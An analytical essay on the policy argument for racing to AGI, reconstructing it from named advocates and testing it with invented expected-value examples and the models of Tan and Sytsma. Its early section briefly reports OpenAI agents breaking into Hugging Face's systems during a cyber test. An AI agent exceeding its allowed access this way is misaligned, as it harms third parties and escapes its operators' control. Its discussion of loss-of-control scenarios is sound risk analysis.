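# Should a government race to AGI because a rival's success would be worse than its own failure?

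## What is the argument, and who has made it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive domain. A machine that can do most cognitive work can also help to design better machines, so a country that reaches AGI may reach superintelligence soon after. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that this would take about a year, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

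A government that takes this prospect seriously has to decide how fast its own country should develop AI. Racing means speeding up frontier AI development (work on the most capable current systems) to reach AGI before a rival, and accepting less time for safety work. Restraint means holding back frontier development, alone or by agreement, to gain time for safety work. Safety work here means research and testing that helps people keep AI systems doing what their operators want.

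The worst outcome such work aims to prevent is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in a way that people can no longer stop or reverse. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named loss of control as one of two major risks from AI. The other was too much power in the hands of one person or company.

Governments can have several reasons to race, among them money, prestige and the hope that a country with a lead can spend some of it on safety. One argument stands apart because it concedes from the start that things may go badly at home. It compares two bad outcomes:

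1. If a country's own AI programme fails, other countries share the loss, and people can recover from it.
2. If a rival reaches AGI first and keeps control of it (a "rival's success"), the loss falls on one side and is permanent, because the rival then sets international terms.
3. Racing makes the rival's success less likely.
4. So a government should race.

The argument is appealing partly because it doesn't require anyone to believe that AGI is near or that the home programme will go well. The reasoning resembles that of a household that insures its house but not its kettle, because it can replace the kettle. If steps 1 and 2 are both true, a government has reason to accept a higher chance of the loss it can absorb in exchange for a lower chance of the loss it can't.

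Step 4 follows only with one more assumption, that racing reduces the expected harm from a rival's success by more than it increases the expected harm from failure at home. Whether that is true depends on how bad failure is, and people use "failure" to mean very different events.

### What "failure" and "shared" can mean

A programme shortfall is a national AI effort that spends its money and does not reach its goal. For example, a government might spend a hundred billion dollars on AGI and end up with a mediocre chatbot and some large data centres. Taxpayers would be poorer, but the data centres would still have some use and the government could try again.

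A contained accident is harm from an AI system that people can stop and repair. In a recent example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July 2026, and OpenAI then moved to contain them. Kumari cites the episode as one reason for stronger testing and monitoring. Loss of control is a different kind of failure because, by definition, people cannot repair it.

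"Shared" is also ambiguous. It can mean that everyone suffers, or that no one loses ground to a rival. The second meaning concerns what scholars of international politics call relative gains, or what a state gains or loses compared with its rival rather than in absolute terms. If a disaster harms two states equally, neither loses ground to the other, but both are worse off.

| Kind of failure | Can people recover? | Does everyone suffer? | Does the country keep its ground against the rival? |
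|---|---|---|---|
| Programme shortfall | Yes, at a price | No, mainly its own taxpayers | Only if the rival falls short too |
| Contained accident | Yes | Only if the harm crosses borders | Only if the rival suffers a similar setback |
| Loss of control | No | Yes, if it spreads worldwide | Yes, if it strikes both alike |

Step 1 requires a failure that is both recoverable and shared. A shortfall is recoverable but hardly shared. It can even be one way the rival succeeds, since a country whose programme stalls while the rival's continues has lost the race. In that case, the shortfall can't also be the mild alternative to losing. Loss of control may well be shared in both senses, but it isn't recoverable. Only a contained accident can meet both conditions, and only when the harm spreads fairly evenly.

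Step 1 can therefore easily sound better than it is. Someone who calls failure "recoverable" while thinking of a shortfall, and "shared" while thinking of a loss of control, is combining the tolerable features of two different events.

A government that cares whether its citizens survive can't dismiss a disaster just because it hits its rival equally hard and leaves their relative rank unchanged. So the argument is strongest when "failure" means wasted money or an accident that engineers can clean up, and much weaker when it includes losing control of the AGI.

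### Who supplies which step

The conclusion has the clearest official source, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in October 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for American national security. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the USCC's report for that year, recommends that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, modelled on the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb. The Washington Times (2024) noted that this was the Commission's top recommendation. It included multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating in defence procurement.

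In 2024, the commissioners defined AGI as AI that would match or beat humans across all cognitive domains and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the ordinary sense. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a Commission staff paper from March, restates that definition.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, justified the race by telling Reuters that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a mild form of step 2, because a balance that has shifted once can shift again. The journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence for the case "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. The political climate still favoured the proposal. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interview with two of the commissioners, described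 a bipartisan appetite to outcompete China and little interest in Washington in regulating the industry.

Aschenbrenner makes the claim that a rival's success would be permanent. He called a chapter of his June 2024 series "The Free World Must Prevail". His own short summary of the chapter, reproduced on Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness* page, opens with the claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". The extreme case is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all other states. *Summary of Situational Awareness* reports his view that if China reached superintelligence first, it might be able to set up a stable totalitarian world regime. The stability matters because the world could hope to recover from an unstable regime. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026),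 he described the stakes as "what the world order for the next century will be".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the same permanence as something to hope for. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by building fast and partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and then share some of the benefits with countries that support it. He hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and the democracies had the upper hand. If a lead in AI could keep one coalition on top indefinitely, it could presumably do the same for that coalition's rival, which is the danger described in step 2.

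Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, wrote in "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023) that the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance in it and the West does not.

By July 2025, a version of this argument was American policy. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration described a race for global dominance in AI and argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This claim belongs to step 2 because it is about who sets the terms. But it is about the size of an industry, and a country could have the largest AI industry without being the first to reach AGI.

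Trump has given the shortest version of the argument. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower development, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Later that month he said the same of "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, as Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reported. At a White House event he also said that the race would have a winner and a loser, and doubted that anyone could come second. The Russian newspaper MK.ru's account of that event, *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), notes that he gave no timetable or terms for the contest.

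That omission matters because step 2 compares a home failure with a definite event, the rival getting to AGI first. If the race has no finish line, any narrowing of the gap can be mistaken for the start of defeat. Some of the talk in Congress already sounds like this. Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks worry about China eroding the American lead.

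Hardly anyone argues for step 3 at length. It mostly appears as the claim that slowing down would hand the lead to China. Amodei accepts a version of this even in his 2026 call for a slower pace. Besides racing, though, a government can try to make a rival's success less likely by slowing the rival down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both American parties were pressing for stricter controls on exports of AI chips to China that month. To the extent that such controls work, they give a government some of the benefit claimed in step 3 without requiring it to cut time for safety at home.

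None of these people defended step 1, the claim that a failed AI programme would be a shared and recoverable loss, and Aschenbrenner comes close to denying it. He thinks reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than humans is an unsolved but solvable problem, and he warns in his chapter summary on the Bmann Consulting page that failure "could easily be catastrophic". Andreessen, by contrast, dismissed the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error. Trump told reporters that critics of AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", and according to the Associated Press report, he also thinks winning would help to address the risks.

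So people who urge racing tend to dismiss loss of control because they think it unlikely or trust the leader to prevent it. Either view may be right, but step 1 covers loss of control only if people could recover from it, and neither view gives a reason to think they could.

The four-step argument is therefore a reconstruction, since none of these texts contains all of it. The Commission supplies the conclusion, Aschenbrenner and Amodei supply the claim that a rival's success could be permanent, and Andreessen and Trump rank the dangers. The reader has to supply the claim that the government's own failure would be less bad. The argument is still worth reconstructing because, without something like step 1, the danger of losing to China is no reason to accept more danger at home.

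*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers one explanation of why that half goes unspoken. It draws on the work of Nathan Sears, who distinguished between treating a danger as a threat to the nation, which calls for military strength and deterrence, and treating it as a threat to humanity. In Sears's account, the national framing repeatedly prevailed during the twentieth century, which is why states did too little about threats to everyone. The distinction closely fits the two senses of "shared". Someone guarding one nation against another would hardly see a disaster that strikes both equally as a defeat.

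### Has the official position changed since?

The Commission no longer seems to prioritise its call for an AGI programme. Its first recommendation in 2025 was a new body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The commissioners did warn of irreversible consequences that year, but about a Chinese head start in quantum computing. They mentioned AI there only in passing, writing that whoever leads in quantum "(and artificial intelligence)" will control the encryption of the digital economy, in a passage quoted by Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

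USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, makes 30 recommendations and has a chapter on China's bid to control the whole chain of AI production "from Wafer to Weights". The AI recommendations covered in Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language summary, *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), are fairly modest. One would require independent security reviews and time-limited permits before Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) could be used in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. Another would make chip exporters certify that their sales to China do not reduce American capacity. The summary mentions no AGI programme. Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns* suggests that the broader fear is as strong as ever, describing a 705-page account of Beijing's drive to reshape the global order.

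Two days later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese AI models, and it contains the closest recent official counterpart to step 2. The chairmen compare cheap Chinese models with the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying because it was affordable and worked. They write that by the time Washington understands the danger, the technology is deep inside the country's networks, and removing it takes years and billions of dollars. This is a persuasive warning about dependence, but it counts against step 2, because a loss that a country can undo with years and billions of dollars is recoverable.

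### The same argument from Beijing

Other governments could follow the same four steps as the United States. A Chinese official could start from the same premise, that a failed Chinese programme would be a setback China could recover from, and then ask what would happen if the United States reached AGI first.

The Chinese state press already offers material for an answer. Global Times' *USCC’s Arrogant Report Lacks Ability to Understand China and the World* (2025), a reply to the Commission's 2025 report, accuses Washington of having "turned technological leadership into a tool of containment". Its examples are the blockade on semiconductor equipment, the American trade blacklist known as the entity list, and pressure on the Netherlands and South Korea to take sides. The editorial doesn't call for a race to AGI, but an official who believed its account would expect an American AGI to make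 the containment permanent, and could then apply steps 3 and 4 unchanged. Readers in Beijing would see Amodei's eternal 1991 as a fair description of what they should fear.

An American government that accepts the argument should therefore expect China to find it just as convincing, and plan for a rival that speeds up too. Kumari points out that countries outside the contest may have to live within systems shaped by Washington and Beijing. An official in New Delhi or Brasília could accept steps 1 and 2 about either leader, or both, but step 3 would not hold for their country if no programme it could afford would change who arrives first.

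## How does comparing the two outcomes lead to racing?

Step 4 assumes that racing prevents more harm than it adds. To check this, a government has to measure the harm from a rival's success and the harm from its own failure on the same scale, then multiply each by its probability. The numbers in the examples below are invented to show which parts of the argument the conclusion depends on.

### A worked example

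Suppose a government's rival is already racing to AGI. The government scores today's world, in which nobody has AGI, at 0. It scores reaching AGI first and keeping control of it at +1, the rival doing so at -1, and loss of control at -C, whoever causes it.

If the government races, the chance of loss of control is 20%. In the other 80% of cases, the two sides are equally likely to be first, so each has a 40% chance of a safe success. If the government holds back, the chance of loss of control falls to 15%, because one side is taking more care. But in the remaining 85% of cases, the government comes first only one time in five. That gives it a 17% chance of a safe success and its rival a 68% chance.

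- Racing: 0.40 - 0.40 - 0.20C = **-0.20C**
- Holding back: 0.17 - 0.68 - 0.15C = **-0.51 - 0.15C**

Racing adds 0.51 to the score by improving the odds of being first, and subtracts 0.05C by making loss of control 5 percentage points more likely. The two effects balance when C is 0.51 ÷ 0.05, or 10.2. The government should race if C is below 10.2 and hold back if it is above.

Suppose a rival is certain to succeed, but an official could prevent this and keep the world as it is by accepting some risk of losing control of AI. The official would accept a risk of up to 10% if C is 10, but no more than 1% if C is 100.

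### What moves the threshold

Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone, except that the fourth row raises both risks together.

| Change | Racing scores | Holding back scores | Racing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -0.20C | -0.51 - 0.15C | C is below 10.2 |
| Holding back leaves the risk at 20% | -0.20C | -0.48 - 0.20C | Always, by 0.48 |
| Holding back cuts the risk to 10% | -0.20C | -0.54 - 0.10C | C is below 5.4 |
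| Both risks are 30 points higher (50% and 45%) | -0.50C | -0.33 - 0.45C | C is below 6.6 |
| A rival's success costs only 0.2 | 0.32 - 0.20C | 0.034 - 0.15C | C is below about 5.7 |
| A rival's success costs 3 | -0.80 - 0.20C | -1.87 - 0.15C | C is below 21.4 |
| A government that holds back is still first 40% of the time | -0.20C | -0.17 - 0.15C | C is below 3.4 |

The second row is the most important. If restraint does nothing to reduce the risk of losing control, that risk is the same whether or not the government races. Even a 20% chance of catastrophe is then no reason to choose one option over the other, and the government should race even if C is a million.

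The change in risk that racing causes therefore matters much more than the level of risk. Raising both risks by 30 points lowers the threshold from 10.2 to 6.6, and only because a more likely disaster leaves less for either side to win. Shrinking the gap between the two risks from 5 points to 1 would raise the threshold to almost 50. Someone who argues against racing because AGI is dangerous therefore also needs to show that racing makes it more dangerous.

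In this example, the case for racing depends on step 1, the claim that failure is "recoverable", which means that C is small. If the worst possible accident is as bad as two rival successes, C is 2. Racing then scores -0.40 and holding back -0.81, so racing is clearly better. If C is 50, racing scores -10 and holding back about -8, so holding back is better.

This reasoning assumes that the rival will behave the same way whatever the government does. If the rival would slow down when the government did, the government would also need to consider how its choice affects the rival's.

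### "Better dead than Red"

Some officials might accept that loss of control is irreversible and still set C low, because they think a rival's success would be about as bad. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang raise this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. They think similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

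Taken literally, the slogan means that C is below 1. If a government would accept a risk of 10% or more to avoid a rival's certain success, C is at most 10, and even 10 is just inside the range where racing comes out ahead in the example.

This describes how officials might rank the outcomes and isn't evidence that any of them do. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a gamble would be a terrible idea, and write that if several powers took it at once, it would amount to global Russian roulette. They contrast it with the physicist Arthur Compton's answer to Robert Oppenheimer that the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test was at most three in a million. An official who applied that limit to a rival's success would set C above 300,000, and would refuse to race even if racing added only two chances in a million.

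The ranking they describe also equates lagging behind with a rival's success. An official who scores both at -1 will race to avoid lagging behind, even though it may do very little harm.

### Why a shared loss looks cheap to a state that cares about rank

A government can also discount a disaster because its rival would suffer it too. Realists in international relations expect states to worry about their relative position, because no world government will protect them if a stronger state turns on them. Realists therefore think states often refuse deals that would benefit them, for fear that the other side would benefit more. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) put this worry about relative gains at the centre of a long debate. It criticised scholars who thought international institutions could overcome much of the difficulty of getting states to cooperate.

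A simple way to write the concern is:

score = own payoff - k × (rival's payoff - own payoff)

Let k measure how much the state minds a gap between its own outcome and its rival's. If one side's safe success brings the other an equal loss, then with k at 1 a rival's success scores -3 instead of -1, because the state suffers the loss and also minds the gap of 2. The government's own success rises to +3. Loss of control still scores -C, since it harms both sides equally and opens no gap. The threshold in the worked example rises from 10.2 to 30.6. Concern for rank therefore makes racing more attractive, but a bad enough loss of control still outweighs it.

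By contrast, a state that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival would score its own success at +2, a rival's at -2 and loss of control at 0. Racing would then beat holding back by 1.02, whatever the value of C. Worse, the state's expected score from holding back would rise as loss of control became more likely, because loss of control scores higher than a rival's success. I doubt any government wants that, but it follows from caring only about how it compares with its rival.

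*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) avoids this absurdity by tracing the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face, where earlier work had mostly traced it to their preferences. On this view, a state worries about falling behind because of what a rival could do with its advantage. For example, in the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018), arms affect how states settle their disputes as well as whether they can deter an attack. But if rank matters because it protects a country, a disaster that destroys the country is still a serious loss even if it also destroys the rival.

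Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more states or when the underlying payoffs don't already form a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The United States and China come close to the two-state case, so the presence of other states does little to reduce the concern for them.

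His critics thought even this too optimistic. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model left out other reasons a state might care about a gap. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, disputed the claim about the number of states because he thought it rested on two inaccurate assumptions. These objections don't support the assumption that a state cares only about rank. The dispute is over how large k is and when it is large.

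### Tan's model, in which the disaster cancels out

The finance scholar David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that a state can disregard a shared disaster even if it doesn't care about its rank. Under standard investment theory, a firm should wait before making a risky, irreversible investment. Tan asks what happens when a rival may take the whole prize while the state waits, and a failure would ruin everyone.

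Two equally capable states are developing AGI, and each cares only about its expected payoff. The game ends when one of them deploys. That state becomes the leader, and the other becomes the follower. The chance that the AGI is safe, π, depends on the time τ spent on safety research before deployment:

π = 1 - e^(-λτ)

The constant λ measures how fast research improves safety. If λ were 0.2 a year, five years of research would give a 63% chance of safe AGI and ten years an 86% chance, so the later years add less.

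The leader pays a cost I to deploy. If the AGI is safe, it is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. If it isn't safe, both states lose D, which is Tan's counterpart to C:

- Leader: (1 - S)πV - (1 - π)D - I
- Follower: SπV - (1 - π)D

The last step is to find the value of V at which a state is indifferent between leading and following. The term (1 - π)D appears in both payoffs, so it drops out, leaving:

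V = I ÷ ((1 - 2S)π)

This is the preemption threshold, the point above which a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so. The threshold doesn't contain D, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The same effect appears in the second row of the table, where restraint left the risk at 20%.

In an invented example, the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 1, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and D is 20. The preemption threshold is then 1.25. If AGI is worth 4, the leader's expected payoff is 3.2 - 4 - 1 = -1.8 and the follower's is -4. Deploying therefore leads to an expected loss, but a smaller one than letting the rival deploy.

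A state with no rival would deploy only if deployment was worthwhile in itself. V would have to reach what Tan calls the survival threshold, (I + (1 - π)D) ÷ ((1 - S)π), which is 6.25 here. The "suicide region" is the range between the preemption threshold of 1.25 and the survival threshold, where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse disaster widens this region, since doubling D to 40 raises the survival threshold to 11.25 and leaves the preemption threshold unchanged.

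Each side would score 0 if nobody deployed, but the usual logic of preemption makes waiting hard to sustain. Suppose both expect deployment to become worthwhile next year. Each would then do better to deploy a day before the other, because losing one day of research hardly changes the risk. Knowing this, each has reason to deploy a day before that, and so on back to the preemption threshold.

In Tan's account, a state survives a nuclear standoff if it doesn't strike, so the harm of war counts against striking and doesn't cancel out of the comparison. Holding back AGI doesn't protect a state in the same way, because the other side's mistakes can still harm it.

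Tan describes a race that has already begun. He contrasts his result with a RAND model of the earlier choice whether to race at all. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if failure would be bad enough.

### When the disaster stops cancelling

D cancels only because Tan compares deploying now with a rival deploying an equally safe system at the same moment. If the chance of ruin depends on who deploys, or on how quickly, D no longer cancels.

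Tan works through one such case himself. If a government thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the advantage of leading over following, with S at 0, becomes:

πV - I + D × (own π - rival's π)

He calls the last term the "saviour premium". With the numbers above and a rival whose AGI has only a 60% chance of being safe, the premium is 4, which is large enough that the government would deploy an AGI worth nothing just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. A larger D now makes the government more eager to race. Two governments can each believe that the other's AGI would be more dangerous, though they can't both be right.

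The term can also be negative, which Tan doesn't pursue. If the rival's AGI had a 90% chance of being safe, leading would beat following by only 0.2. With D at 40, the government would do better to let the rival go first. A government that takes the saviour argument seriously has to accept that it could turn out to be the more dangerous of the two.

Speed matters in the same way. Suppose a government's restraint takes some pressure off its rival, which then tests for longer, raising the chance of safe AGI from 80% to 85%. Going first still brings an advantage of 3.2 - 1 = 2.2, but it now adds 5 percentage points to the risk of ruin. Dividing the gain by the added risk, as in the worked example, shows that the government should hold back once D exceeds 2.2 ÷ 0.05, or 44.

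Whether Tan's comparison is reasonable therefore depends on the decision. It's close to right when two states have finished systems and one can deploy a day earlier. But when a government is deciding whether to spend years racing, its choice may change how much safety work both countries do before anyone has a system to deploy. The cancellation can't settle that decision because it assumes there is no such effect, which is the point in dispute.

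Tan lists the assumption that D is the same for both states as a limitation, but it is less of a problem than it seems. Each state compares its own loss if it leads with its own loss if it follows, so D would cancel for both even if one stood to lose ten times as much as the other, provided that neither state's expected loss depended on who deployed.

The size of the disaster doesn't affect the model's preemption threshold, but the chance of safe AGI does, because an unsafe AGI wins its owner nothing. The short policy version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore overstates the model's result when it claims that "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

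### Would a smaller disaster change anything?

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not deter governments from racing unless it led them to change the payoffs, although many people hope that such a "warning shot" would frighten them into slowing down. The disaster might convince both sides that D is larger than they had thought, but the preemption threshold doesn't depend on D. If each side thinks it is the safer one, a larger D would even speed up the race.

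This holds only if the accident changes governments' estimates of how bad a disaster would be, and not of how likely one is. A real accident would probably change their estimates of likelihood at least as much. If both governments cut their estimate of the chance of safe AGI from 80% to 20%, the preemption threshold in the example rises from 1.25 to 5, and an AGI worth 4 is no longer worth deploying, even to get ahead of a rival. If they cut it only to 40%, the threshold rises to 2.5, which is still below 4, so the race continues. An accident at home should also make it harder for a government to keep believing that its own systems are safer than its rival's.

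### Two ways to change the payoffs

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. One of his two main remedies is liability. A state would put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deploying, and would lose that money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Because only the leader pays, the charge doesn't cancel when a state compares the two outcomes. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both states taken together. The liability is twice D because both states suffer the disaster. In the example, the deposit would be 40, and the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 11.25.

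Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin. He offers the rule as a guide to the direction of the effect, since even a smaller deposit would raise the threshold. His equation may also overstate the deposit required. In the equation, the leader loses the deposit only if the AGI proves unsafe, but in his description the leader forfeits it for any uncertified deployment. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 8 would have the same effect in the example as one of 40.

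The harder problem is finding someone to collect the deposit. A government can impose this rule on its own companies, but no higher authority can impose it on the US and Chinese governments. Tan also accepts that a state might gladly forfeit the deposit in return for world dominance.

His other remedy is to share the prize, for instance through a treaty that commits the winner to pass on part of what AGI earns. A larger S leaves the follower better off, which makes leading less urgent. With D at 20, a share of about 44% would raise the preemption threshold to the same 11.25, and an equal split would remove the motive to preempt. Tan would combine sharing with verification, which lets each state check what the other is doing. Verification alone could calm the early years of a race but then set off a sprint at the end, when the state that is behind sees that it is about to lose.

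Sharing the prize would also weaken the original argument for racing, because it makes a rival's success less bad. In the worked example, reducing that harm from 1 to 0.2 lowered the threshold for C from 10.2 to about 5.7. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after it has won. If AGI gives the winner the total dominance that Tan assumes, the loser cannot force it to share.

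## Would a rival's lead last?

Step 2 of the argument is that a rival who reaches AGI first will stay ahead for good. Countries have often come second to an important technology and then caught up, so AGI would have to be unusual for step 2 to be true.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead big enough for complete world domination. For step 2, the lead also has to last, so that the gap doesn't close unless the leader allows it. That happens only if a follower can't catch up through investment, copy or steal what the leader has built, or rely on weapons that stop the leader from exploiting its position.

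In the worked example, a rival's success counted as a loss of 1, and the government was better off racing if C was below 10.2. Suppose instead that a lead has an even chance of lasting, and that a temporary lead matters only a fifth as much as a permanent one. The expected loss from a rival's success falls to 0.6, and the threshold for C falls to about 8. But the government's own lead would be just as fragile. If that reduces the value of its own success to 0.6 as well, the threshold falls to about 6.

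### How a lead could feed on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AGI would grow instead of fading. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that leaves followers further and further behind, with no policy open to them that restores the balance in time to matter.

His model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them:

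- **Technology (x):** how good each side's AI is.
- **Deployment (z):** how widely each side puts its AI to work.
- **Hardware (h):** the chips, data centres and energy each side has for running AI.
- **Capital (κ):** other productive assets, such as factories.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means parity, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Together they determine the gap in income per person, y:

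y = 0.3κ + 0.7(x + z)

Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows (λ and τ have different meanings here from those in Tan's model):

- yearly change in x = λx × x + β × z
- yearly change in z = λz × z + ρ × x - τ × (z - h)
- yearly change in h = λh × h + μ × y

Each λ term is the rate at which a gap would grow or shrink by itself. If λx is -0.14, imitation by the follower halves the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better AI helps its owner build still better AI, and the gap widens without help from the rest of the economy. Many people have this "intelligence explosion" in mind when they call a lead in AGI permanent.

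The other terms link the gaps. Using AI widely teaches the leader how to improve it (β), better AI encourages wider use (ρ), and extra income pays for extra hardware (μ). The τ term applies only when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware advantage can support. Then the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation and in the income formula, because a bloc can't earn income or learn from AI it can't run.

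Capital can adjust quickly or slowly. If investors respond at once, the capital gap matches the productivity gap and y is simply x + z. If they respond slowly, the capital gap drifts towards the income gap over many years. This gives four cases:

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | Case 1: the lead grows if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | Case 2: the lead grows if income buys hardware, and hardware improves technology, fast enough |
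| **Capital adjusts slowly** | Case 3: the same test as case 1, but incomes diverge later | Case 4: the same loop as case 2, with a further delay while capital adjusts |

When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if both of these conditions hold:

- λx + λz < 0
- β × ρ < λx × λz

An invented example shows how the second one works. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year if left alone, so the product of the two rates is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and the leader pulls away, even though AI is not improving itself and the follower is steadily copying the leader's technology.

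Scarce hardware slows the leader but can also protect its lead. With fast capital and λx below zero, the gap grows in case 2 if β × μ exceeds λx × (λh + μ). If the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink at 0.2 a year, and the leader's extra income feeds into hardware at a rate (μ) of 0.05, the gap grows once β exceeds 0.6. The follower then can't afford the hardware it would need to learn as fast as the leader.

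### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured β or ρ for a technology that doesn't yet exist, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, with fast or slow capital, and followed the gap for 20 years. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome.

| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
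|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2 | 27.0 | 52.8 |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6 | 22.8 | 56.6 |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0 | 34.4 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes an extreme outcome more likely, but the gap closes in about a fifth of the runs whether the leader starts 3 or 24 months ahead.

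To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the runs in the middle column, the leader's income after 20 years is on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Many neighbouring countries have larger income gaps today.

The percentages in the table depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't mean that AGI has a roughly 50% chance of producing an overwhelming winner. Sytsma drew λx evenly from -0.30 to 0.50, so in about five runs in eight, AI is assumed from the start to improve itself faster than the follower can copy it. These runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reach a 100-fold gap. Another 80 come from the loop between income and hardware, and 2 from the loop between technology and deployment.

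About 78% of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λx reach a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without a positive λx, about 5% reach that gap and more than half converge.

Dominance is possible without an intelligence explosion. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, the technology, deployment and hardware gaps all tend to shrink quickly and AI is about as productive as a human worker, but the leader still extends its lead because β and ρ are both 0.9. In the simulations, though, extreme dominance without an explosion is rare and takes longer to arrive. An official who thinks a rival's lead would be permanent should be able to explain why λx would be positive, or why the other loops would be exceptionally strong.

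### Could the follower still do something about it?

Sytsma took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and tested two policies the follower could adopt when the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to computing hardware and the supplies needed to build more. Under "ecosystem containment", it uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

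| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If there is an intelligence explosion, even strong denial by the follower usually fails, and when it fails it delays the 100-fold gap by only 1.3 years on average. Strong denial works better if the follower applies it while the gap is still small, preventing the extreme outcome about a quarter of the time. Without an explosion, the follower has much more time, and strong denial nearly always works.

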